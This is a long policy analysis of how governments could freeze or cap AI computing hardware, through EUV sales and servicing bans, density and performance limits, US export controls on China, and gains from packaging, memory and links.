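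Governments could instead stop all sales of new machines. If ASML carries out both of its planned expansions, a ban on EUV sales from January 2027 would keep nearly 200 machines out of fabs by the end of 2028. Growth in chip production would slow as fabs finished installing the machines they had already received, but existing production would continue.

That production is large compared with the number of AI chips in the world. If an EUV machine averages 110 wafers an hour over a year, half its rated speed, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the machine can support about 48,000 finished wafers a year. Each wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If two-thirds of them work, one machine supports almost two million a year. Fabs also use EUV machines to make processors for phones and laptops, and could switch some of that capacity to AI. A ban on sales would therefore limit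 the total supply of advanced chips long before it limited the supply of AI chips.

Withdrawing service and spare parts would affect the machines fabs already own. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales, which is a rough indication of how much support the machines need. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines from the early 1990s still work, but ASML has had to redesign electronic parts that suppliers no longer make and recover knowledge it was losing as engineers retired.

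It is uncertain how fast output would fall without this support. EUV machines would probably fail sooner than DUV machines, because they are more complex and the tin that produces their light can contaminate the mirrors. Owners could delay the decline by stockpiling parts, taking some machines apart to repair others, or training their own technicians. ASML already tells investors that customers may do more of their own servicing or hire other companies to do it. A fab that prepared well might therefore run much longer than one that lost support without warning.

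A freeze that allowed existing fabs to keep working would also have to allow them to be serviced. Withdrawing service would then mainly be a threat against owners who broke the rules. The threat would no longer work if the owner's country learned to make the parts itself.

The fastest control would be a legal limit on what each fab may produce. A fab could stop starting new wafers at once, and those already in process would leave the line within about six months. But governments can restrict sales and servicing from the countries that make the tools, whereas a production limit needs the consent of the country where the fab stands, or force. Inspectors would also need continuing access to the fab. The limit would have to cover both the number of wafers and how much the fab prints on them, because

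transistors made = wafers × usable area per wafer × transistors per unit of area

If a government fixed only the number of wafers, a fab that doubled its density would still make twice as many transistors.

### Defining a limit that a court could enforce

Chipmakers call their manufacturing generations "7 nm" or "3 nm", but these names do not describe anything an inspector could measure. Fabs print the finest features of "28 nm" chips with a single exposure on immersion machines, which cannot print a half-pitch below 36 nm that way. A company could comply with a ban on production "below 3 nm" by renaming its next process.

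A law could limit transistor density instead. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814 mm² chip, an average of 98 million per square millimetre. Anyone can calculate this average from the chip's size and published transistor count, and an independent laboratory can check it under a microscope.

However, the average density depends on the design as well as the manufacturing process. Memory cells, logic circuits and the circuits that connect a chip to the outside world have different densities. A designer could bring a chip under the limit by leaving part of it empty, even though the fab could print much denser circuits.

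One solution is to measure standard building blocks that appear in almost every processor. In 2017 Mark Bohr of Intel proposed a weighted average of two of them:

density = 0.6 × density of a simple logic gate + 0.4 × density of a flip-flop

A flip-flop is a small circuit that stores one bit. An inspector could find and measure both circuits on a finished chip, and empty space elsewhere on the chip would not affect the measurements. A company could still lower its score by changing the circuits' layout, so a well-designed rule would also limit physical dimensions such as the spacing of transistor gates and of the finest wires.

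US export rules have moved toward defining advanced chips by their physical features. The 2022 rules defined advanced processors partly by a node name, "16/14 nm", and partly by whether their transistors rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. For DRAM, the United States switched in 2024 from a node measured by half-pitch to limits that include memory cell area and bits per square millimetre.

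Rules for lithography machines are easier to write. Export authorities already use the resolution formula to decide which machines need a licence. Dutch rules also consider how accurately a machine aligns one layer with another, which determines how well it can do multiple patterning. A machine's wavelength and numerical aperture are fixed, so its owner cannot relabel them.

A density limit would not stop companies from making larger chips or more of them. Governments would need separate limits on chip performance or the number of chips produced to prevent that.

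### The export controls on China as a test

The closest real test of these controls is the attempt by the United States and its allies to keep China from making advanced chips. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there. Since 2022 the restrictions have also covered many other tools, including some immersion DUV machines. The United States also limits how its citizens and residents can help advanced Chinese fabs with equipment from other countries. In January 2025 the Netherlands began requiring licences for more measuring and inspection machines.

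Chinese fabs could still buy a lot of equipment. Customers in China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales in 2024 and 29% in 2025. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The controls were therefore a test of what happens when a country loses access to the best tools but can keep buying older ones.

#### What SMIC made without EUV

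Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, lost access to EUV machines but still made 7 nm-class chips by using multiple patterning on DUV machines. The chips appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC began mass production at 7 nm.

The controls had more effect on quantity and cost. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders do not know its exact failure rate. But people with knowledge of China's chip programme told Reuters that the restrictions had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips and slowed the country's progress towards self-sufficiency for years. Multiple patterning would be expected to have this effect, since it uses more machine time per wafer and wastes more chips. Huawei partly compensates by linking together larger numbers of weaker chips.

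Under a cap on tools, fabs would probably still find ways to make better chips than the machines were meant to produce, but in smaller numbers and at a higher price. The cap would therefore help keep compute scarce, but it would be much less useful for stopping a government that will pay almost any price for a limited number of chips.

#### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an EUV machine. The team, which included former ASML engineers, completed it in early 2025. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and can generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report. The Chinese government aimed to make chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

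The Shenzhen project shows how a country can get around a ban on sales. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. China has offered foreign-based chip specialists signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000. Some of the project's recruits work under false names. The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates are filmed as they take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reassemble them.

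The team's main obstacle is optics, because it has struggled to get anything as precise as Zeiss's mirrors. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype work with its own optical system, but that system still needs a lot of improvement. This difficulty supports focusing a cap on the suppliers that are hardest to replace.

Forecasts of when China will have a commercially useful EUV machine differ widely. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines first produced commercial chips in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reports one analyst's estimate that China's technology is about where ASML's was in 2004. At ASML's pace, China would need about another 15 years. But Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial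 EUV works.

By October 2026 the project had apparently still not produced a usable machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, describes a prototype light source from the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex, which promises to commercialise it within three to five years. The prototype's reported performance is far below what a fab needs, and experts doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless.

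#### China's own DUV machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a state-backed company in Shanghai was reported in July 2026 to have begun mass production, with the first machines due at SMIC and two other chipmakers before the end of the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted that China would not make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

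The prediction could still turn out to be right, because a few machines do not amount to commercial-scale production. James puts planned Chinese production at five DUV machines a year, against ASML's 130 immersion machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) also describes the next stage as limited commercial use. Ahn recalled that China had announced a DUV machine with the same type of laser some years ago, and said he had yet to hear of a fab using it for mass production.

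In November the Chinese toolmaker SMEE said it now buys over 90% of the key components for its chip-printing machines within China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If SMEE is right and the machines work well, a later ban on foreign parts would do much less damage. Five machines a year could be enough to supply a small government programme, though they would not replace ASML's deliveries.

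#### Whether to withdraw servicing

The US Congress is now considering the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop ASML from servicing immersion DUV machines in China as well as selling them there. The bill could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Allied countries would have 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. If they refused, the United States could impose restrictions on its own.

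The Dutch government opposes the bill and says each country should decide its own export controls. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed the government, partly to protect ASML, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). In late November, Congress was still negotiating the bill's text and might attach it to the annual US defence bill.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. Chinese fabs have little reason to accept unproven local machines while they can buy reliable ones from ASML, and a ban would remove that option. However, China was already spending heavily on its own machines when it could still buy ASML's.

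China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earth elements used in the magnets in ASML's machines, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had prepared for a shortage and saw no material effect on its customers, but longer restrictions might be harder to handle.

### When the frontier stops moving

The export controls hold back one country while the rest of the world moves ahead. SMIC reached 7 nm about five years after TSMC, but by then TSMC was making 3 nm chips. The controls kept China behind even though its fabs improved. If a worldwide freeze had capped chips at 7 nm in 2018, SMIC would have caught up in 2023, and any further secret progress would have put it ahead.

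A freeze would therefore need to prevent progress that export controls only need to slow. This seems possible for a while, because 18 years passed between ASML's prototype and commercial chips, and Barnett points out that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. But these timescales describe the first company to develop a technology. A country that copies EUV can learn from existing machines and the people who built them. ASML has more than 44,000 employees, and a freeze that ended their work on new machines would give some of them a reason to look for jobs elsewhere.

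In other ways a freeze could be stronger than the controls on China. If every country with advanced fabs took part, no chipmaker could keep buying slightly older machines while developing its own. Toolmakers would stop producing better parts that could later be resold. China could also join the agreement rather than be its target. It would then have promised to halt the Shenzhen project and could let inspectors confirm that it had.

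China would have little reason to accept a freeze at today's levels, because its fabs would remain generations behind Taiwan's for as long as the agreement lasted. Governments could offer it a guaranteed share of TSMC's chips, or lower the density limit for everyone to what SMIC can produce. The lower limit would treat all countries alike, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to stop making their best chips.

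## Limiting the performance of chips by rule

Governments could set a legal limit on the computing performance of each chip, regardless of how it is made, instead of limiting how densely fabs may print transistors. The United States has applied such a limit to chips sold to China since 2022. It has rewritten the rule several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just outside it.

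### How the rules measure a chip

The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US export-control agency, defines this in effect as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation uses the manufacturer's advertised peak speed, totaled across all the processors on the chip.

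| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from its working memory. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 versions of its chips for Chinese customers.

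### Chips designed to the limit

The first rule, from October 2022, restricted a chip only if it reached a performance score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of these to avoid the restriction. It kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 and slowed their links to 400 GB/s to make the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, the basis of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

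The agency concluded that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones. In October 2023 it kept the performance threshold, as the National Law Review notes, but stopped using link speed as a test. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic circuits in mm²

Without this measure, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Four chips with a TPP of 4,700 each would do more arithmetic than an H100. The 2023 rule therefore set lower thresholds for chips that pack their performance into a small area:

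| Data-centre chip | Sale to China |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Needs a licence, normally refused |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Needs a licence, normally refused |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800, and density of 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the agency, which has 25 days to object |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the agency, which has 25 days to object |

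Nvidia's next design, the H20, avoided all four conditions. Its TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100, but with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is only 2.9.

The density rule made computing more expensive. Today's lithography machines can print a chip of at most about 858 mm². A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 mm² to get its density below 1.6, so no single piece of silicon could reach that TPP without triggering the rule. To match the arithmetic of one H100, a buyer needed nearly seven H20s, and so nearly seven times as much silicon. But the rule had no density limit for chips with a TPP below 1,600, and ten of those could match an H100 if their owner could link them well enough.

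In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and applied the same requirement to other chips that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

### How the ceiling rose

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s still need a licence, but the agency now judges applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The performance level above which it normally refuses applications rose more than fourfold in 26 months.

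The new limits fit products that were already on sale. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, the latter within 1% of the 21,000 limit. The rule also covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it took effect, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limit, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules. A worldwide ceiling could take the form of a list of approved existing models, which would give designers no number to aim for.

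Exporters also may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as they ship to customers in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment. This fixes a weakness of the 2023 formula, which relied on the manufacturer's own figures. Applicants must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch.

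The officials who grant export licences also affect how strict the ceiling is. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the US agency that issues them, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A freeze meant to last decades would need a ceiling that one government could not raise so easily.

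The latest change deals with renting, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can use one over the internet in another country's data centre. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. This did not cover a foreign data centre that bought the chips and rented them out. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap.

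The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US commerce secretary considers these five countries unusually likely to pass chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get licences.

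A worldwide ceiling on new chips would not need rules on renting, because no data centre could buy faster chips than anyone else. Chips designed right up to the limit would still be a problem, and every chipmaker would then have a reason to design them.

### What a single number misses

TPP measures arithmetic, but the speed of running a language model often depends more on how fast the chip reads memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 GB, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 57 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore be faster, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. The H100 does better when serving many users at once, because each read of the weights then produces a token for every user and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

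Chips that are good at running models also help to train them. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, so a limit on arithmetic performance alone would leave this part of training relatively unrestricted.

Fast links between chips matter most when developers split one training run across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced models, and therefore a good place to enforce limits. DeepSeek's use of the H800, whose links are less than half as fast as the H100's, shows that engineers can adapt to slower links, so limiting link speed makes training more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

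Unlike the 2022 rule, a better rule would set separate limits on arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed, and would restrict any chip that exceeded even one of them. These limits still would not cap the number of chips or stop developers from using shorter number formats to get more out of each operation.

Energy efficiency is harder to limit. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run 100,000 chips that each use one kilowatt, including cooling. If new chips have the same speed but use half the power, the site can run 200,000, which doubles its total computing without any chip exceeding the ceiling. Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, cites an estimate that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. If that continued for a decade under a ceiling, the site could run about 20 times as many chips.

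Governments could also limit operations per unit of energy, but that would ban improvements that reduce electricity use and extend battery life. Burns points out that chipmakers got most of their efficiency gains as a side effect of packing transistors more tightly. A freeze on manufacturing technology would therefore slow gains in both speed and efficiency, whereas a limit on speed alone would leave designers free to improve efficiency.

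Burns wants a limit on chips for environmental reasons. He argues that the industry's pursuit of density has created heat problems that need ever more elaborate cooling, and that society should aim for "computational sufficiency", meaning only as much computing as its problems require. He gives no figure for the limit. He also expects the limit to reduce costs and let new companies into the market, which would work against compute scarcity.

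### Restrictions inside the chip

A ceiling could also limit a chip's performance only for certain uses. In 2021 Nvidia tried this with its gaming cards, which had become scarce because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia added a limiter that roughly halved the cards' mining speed and left games unaffected. Users soon recovered much of the lost speed, and by mid-2022 could mine at full speed on most of the restricted cards.

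If a manufacturer slows down a chip to meet a legal ceiling, its owner could later restore the speed. A laboratory test measures only the chip's speed on the day of sale. A law would therefore have to require manufacturers to disable circuits permanently or leave them out. Software restrictions are safer in a data centre that inspectors visit than in millions of homes.

A broader proposal, from the debate over stopping Moore's law, would let costly AI chips run only approved programs. An approver would cryptographically sign each program, and the chip would check the signature before running it. The defender of a freeze in that debate expected the restriction to be annoying but to make little economic difference outside AI.

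A signature proves that someone approved a program, but not that every use of it is safe. Researchers use the same general software to train weather models and language models, so once approvers signed it, it could train almost anything. If they had to approve each large job instead, they would need to know what scientists, film studios and engineers were computing, which is much more intrusive than a phone's checks on its apps.

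Plan A proposes a narrower control, which Scott Alexander describes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chips in licensed data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. Cruder off switches could serve until that technology is ready. Governments could then stop a suspicious data centre without having to approve every program in advance.

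### Sparing ordinary devices

The 2023 export rule exempts chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this exemption covers some high-end gaming chips. The chips in laptops and phones are far below the threshold.

The exemption did not cover the fastest gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599. The card performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,280. Nvidia made a version for China that was about 11% slower, which brought it under the limit.

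On paper, the RTX 4090 does about five times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 bought at the 2025 price of $26,000. However, it has less than a third of the memory and no built-in fast links to other cards. This makes it a poor substitute in large training runs, but the differences are ones of degree. Critics of Plan A therefore object that AI chips are only optimised versions of what billions of consumers already own. Both graphics and AI consist largely of multiplying and adding tables of numbers, and a chip that could not do this would hardly be useful as a computer.

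One defender of chip regulation replied that laws often draw arbitrary lines. US food inspectors object to apple butter if it averages four rodent hairs per 100 grams, but accept three. A critic answered that nobody earns more by adding hairs, whereas chipmakers profit from getting as close to a limit as they can. The critic predicted that regulators would then widen the definition, and might eventually cover almost every computer. Nvidia's record supports the first part of this prediction. The rules do not cover almost every computer so far, since the United States exempted most consumer chips in the same rule that tightened the limits on data-centre chips.

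Plan A would leave consumer devices alone at first. According to Alexander, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. Small chips also work together poorly because of delays between them and limited memory. The largest successful training run across separate sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

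The danger would grow if an AI-driven economic boom greatly increased the production of consumer electronics. If output seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests two responses:

- **Cap-and-trade.** Governments would limit the total and let manufacturers trade permits for their share of it. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence.
- **Redesigned chips.** Manufacturers would change consumer chips so that they could not train AI, and could then sell as many as they liked.

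Governments could also combine the two, with permits only for chips that manufacturers had not redesigned. Without a boom, if consumer computing kept growing at its current rate, it would reach the trigger in the mid-2030s.

With better algorithms, this trigger could come far too late. If the world has eight billion phones and computers, 5% to 10% of them is 400 to 800 million. A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, roughly three to four years of progress at recent rates, would cut the number needed for the same model to between four and eight million. Linking that many devices would still be very difficult, but it would no longer take a visible share of the world's hardware. Allowing consumer devices under Plan A therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress.

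Plan A also does not specify how manufacturers would redesign the chips. Limiting the links between devices would probably bother consumers least, because a game usually runs on a single graphics card. Limiting arithmetic or memory would affect games, video editing and scientific work at home. Some hobbyists already object to any restriction on what they can run on their own computers, including old server hardware they buy cheaply after companies replace it.

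A fixed ceiling would also affect more consumers over time. The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip in 2020, and two years later a gaming card had a higher TPP. Governments that set a ceiling just above today's consumer devices would soon have to either stop those devices from improving or raise the ceiling for everyone.

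## Getting more computing power without smaller transistors

Freezing the process node would stop transistors from shrinking, but designers could still change how chips calculate, how much memory sits beside them and how many chips work together. These kinds of changes account for much of the recent growth in AI hardware. Some could continue for years under a freeze, while others have nearly run out.

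### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Between 2012 and 2023, the peak speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run AI models rose from about 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally split this gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000:

| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | Chips multiply 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones |
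| Complex instructions | 12.5x | One instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers |
| Process | 2.5x | Manufacturing moved from 28 nm to 5 nm |
| Sparsity | 2x | Chips skip some multiplications by zero |

**Number formats.** The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. Chips have since moved to 4 bits. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 7.5 times the speed of the H100. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so going from 4 bits to 1, which allows only two values, would add at most another factor of 4. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

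Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction, since a chip spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and its data. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules for an older instruction that used only 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic. Instructions for Nvidia's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, have the same overhead but use 160 picojoules for arithmetic. Removing that remaining overhead would save only about 16% of the energy, so there is little left to gain this way.

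**Sparsity.** Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to double their speed by skipping zeros when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Skipping more could increase speed further, but only for models that developers have adapted to the pattern of zeros.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for smaller transistors probably understates their contribution. The 2012 chip had 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, so designers could not have fitted as many tensor cores into the older chip. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems*, a 2020 survey, describes the resulting limit as an "accelerator wall", meaning that specialised designs bring smaller and smaller gains once the number of usable transistors stops growing.

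### What independent researchers found

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Their 16-bit speed rose 62% a year, compared with 138% by Nvidia's own measure, which switches to shorter number formats as they become available. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all progress in 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Design therefore looks much less important when the number format stays fixed. One commenter roughly estimates that, at constant precision, computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.35x a year, with denser transistors contributing 1.25x and better design only 1.1x.

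*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, asks instead how much smaller transistors speed up a whole AI task. Its model divides the running time into three parts:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*m* ÷ *s*ₘ + *c* ÷ *s*꜀ + *d* ÷ *s*_d)

Here *m*, *c* and *d* are the shares of time limited by memory bandwidth, arithmetic and delays, and each *s* is the speedup of the corresponding part. For a language model, the assumed values are *m* = 0.26, *c* = 0.64 and *d* = 0.10. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster and, on a middle assumption, shortens delays by a factor of 2.6. Memory bandwidth stays the same, so the whole task runs only 2.9 times faster. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm makes it 1.45 times faster.

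The researchers also simulated a 12 nm chip designed only for AI. In simulation, it trained models 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100, and a larger version was 1.1 times as fast as a 5 nm H100. Nobody has built either version. The larger one has 32 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, which would be a serious handicap with today's large models. The tests also covered only single chips and mostly small, older models. The results suggest that a country restricted to 12 nm could make up for much of its disadvantage through better chip design, but it could probably make that gain only once.

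### Blackwell as a test of a frozen node

Nvidia's move from Hopper, the design of the H100, to Blackwell in 2024 came close to testing how much chips can improve without smaller transistors. Nvidia had no smaller manufacturing process ready, so it used a slightly improved version of Hopper's. Patel and Nishball (2024) calculated in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* that the B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 but uses twice as much silicon, so its speed per square millimetre is only 14% higher.

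The Next Platform similarly reports that each Blackwell die (a single piece of silicon) is about 25% faster than a Hopper die. Putting two dies in one package raises the gain to 2.5x, and using 4-bit numbers raises it to 5x.

The 14% understates what buyers gained. Nvidia reports that Blackwell systems train models about three times as fast as Hopper systems and deliver nearly twice the training performance per dollar. Part of this comes from faster memory and from using numbers with fewer bits. Competition also kept Nvidia from raising prices as steeply as it had for the H100.

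Faster links between GPUs also helped. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs at 900 GB/s each, whereas Hopper servers connected eight at high speed and reached GPUs in other servers at about 50 GB/s. In one simulation by Patel and Nishball, spreading a large model over more than eight Hopper GPUs cut each GPU's output by about 23%.

Even with a node freeze in 2022, computing per dollar could thus have nearly doubled within a few years. The next doubling would be harder, since the move to 4 bits can happen only once.

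### Chiplets and advanced packaging

Because a lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, designers make larger processors from several dies, called chiplets. Advanced packaging joins these dies and their memory closely enough that they work almost as one chip. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS, the dies and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. Hybrid bonding presses the copper contacts of two dies together without solder, which lets manufacturers stack dies with many more connections between them.

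TSMC already makes chip packages 5.5 times the area that a machine can print in one exposure, and TrendForce (2026) reports that more than 98% of them work. TSMC (2026) plans to make packages 14 times the printable area in 2028, with about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks. A Blackwell chip has two dies and eight stacks, so the larger package could hold about five times as much computing silicon without smaller transistors. For 2029, TSMC plans a system 40 times the printable area, which would cover much of a wafer.

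Ten dies still cost about five times as much to make as two, so packaging mainly overcomes limits on each chip's performance and does less to lower the price of computing.

Using smaller dies saves some money by raising yield. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a simple model predicts that 45% of 800 mm² dies will have no defects, compared with 67% of 400 mm² dies. The real saving is smaller than this suggests because manufacturers already sell imperfect dies. The full H100 design has 18,432 cores of one type, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on, so a few faulty cores do not ruin a die.

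Governments could cap packaging by limiting how much computing silicon and how many memory stacks one package may contain. Inspectors could check both with an X-ray machine or by opening a sample. TSMC's dominance and the shortage of packaging capacity would help. TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*), so a ban on equipment sales would slow expansion within a year.

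But this opportunity is shrinking. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Focus Taiwan. Intel offers a rival method, and *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes how shortages are sending work to other chipmakers and assembly firms. Interposers also have much coarser wiring than processors, so many older fabs could make them.

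### Stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips with thousands of vertical wires running through them. It sits next to the processor, which can read it much faster than ordinary memory.

The formula from *Defying Moore* shows that as arithmetic speeds up, memory takes a growing share of the running time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew about 30% a year faster than memory bandwidth among the fastest Nvidia GPUs. Computer scientist John Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that doing many calculations in parallel can hide delays in memory, but cannot overcome a limit on bandwidth.

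A cap on processor nodes would not automatically cover HBM, which is a type of DRAM and has its own manufacturing generations. HBM bandwidth per GPU has grown about 27% a year since 2016. If a package held 20 stacks instead of eight and each was twice as fast, its bandwidth would rise fivefold. A model serving one user could then run almost five times as fast, because it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, but training would gain less.

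High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is easier to control than most other routes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and the United States already restricts exports of separate stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, this limit generally allows the older HBM2 standard but blocks later ones. They report that Chinese companies already make HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. A worldwide cap would therefore have to include China's memory makers as well as the three large suppliers.

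### Optical links and photonic computing

Copper wires lose more of a signal at higher speeds and over longer distances. Optical links carry data as light, which lets designers connect chips across many racks. TSMC began producing a component for such links in 2026 and, according to TrendForce, claims it has four times the energy efficiency of copper and a tenth of the delay.

Better links between chips reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, though they do not make the chips themselves faster. *Defying Moore* cites an estimate that perfect communication would speed up a common step of training enough to improve overall performance by 10% to 40%. Optical links might improve performance further by making much larger clusters practical.

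Photonic computing goes further and does the arithmetic itself with light. A chip encodes numbers in the brightness or timing of light waves, then multiplies and adds them as the waves pass through one another. The chip must then convert the results back into electronic form, which uses energy and adds noise.

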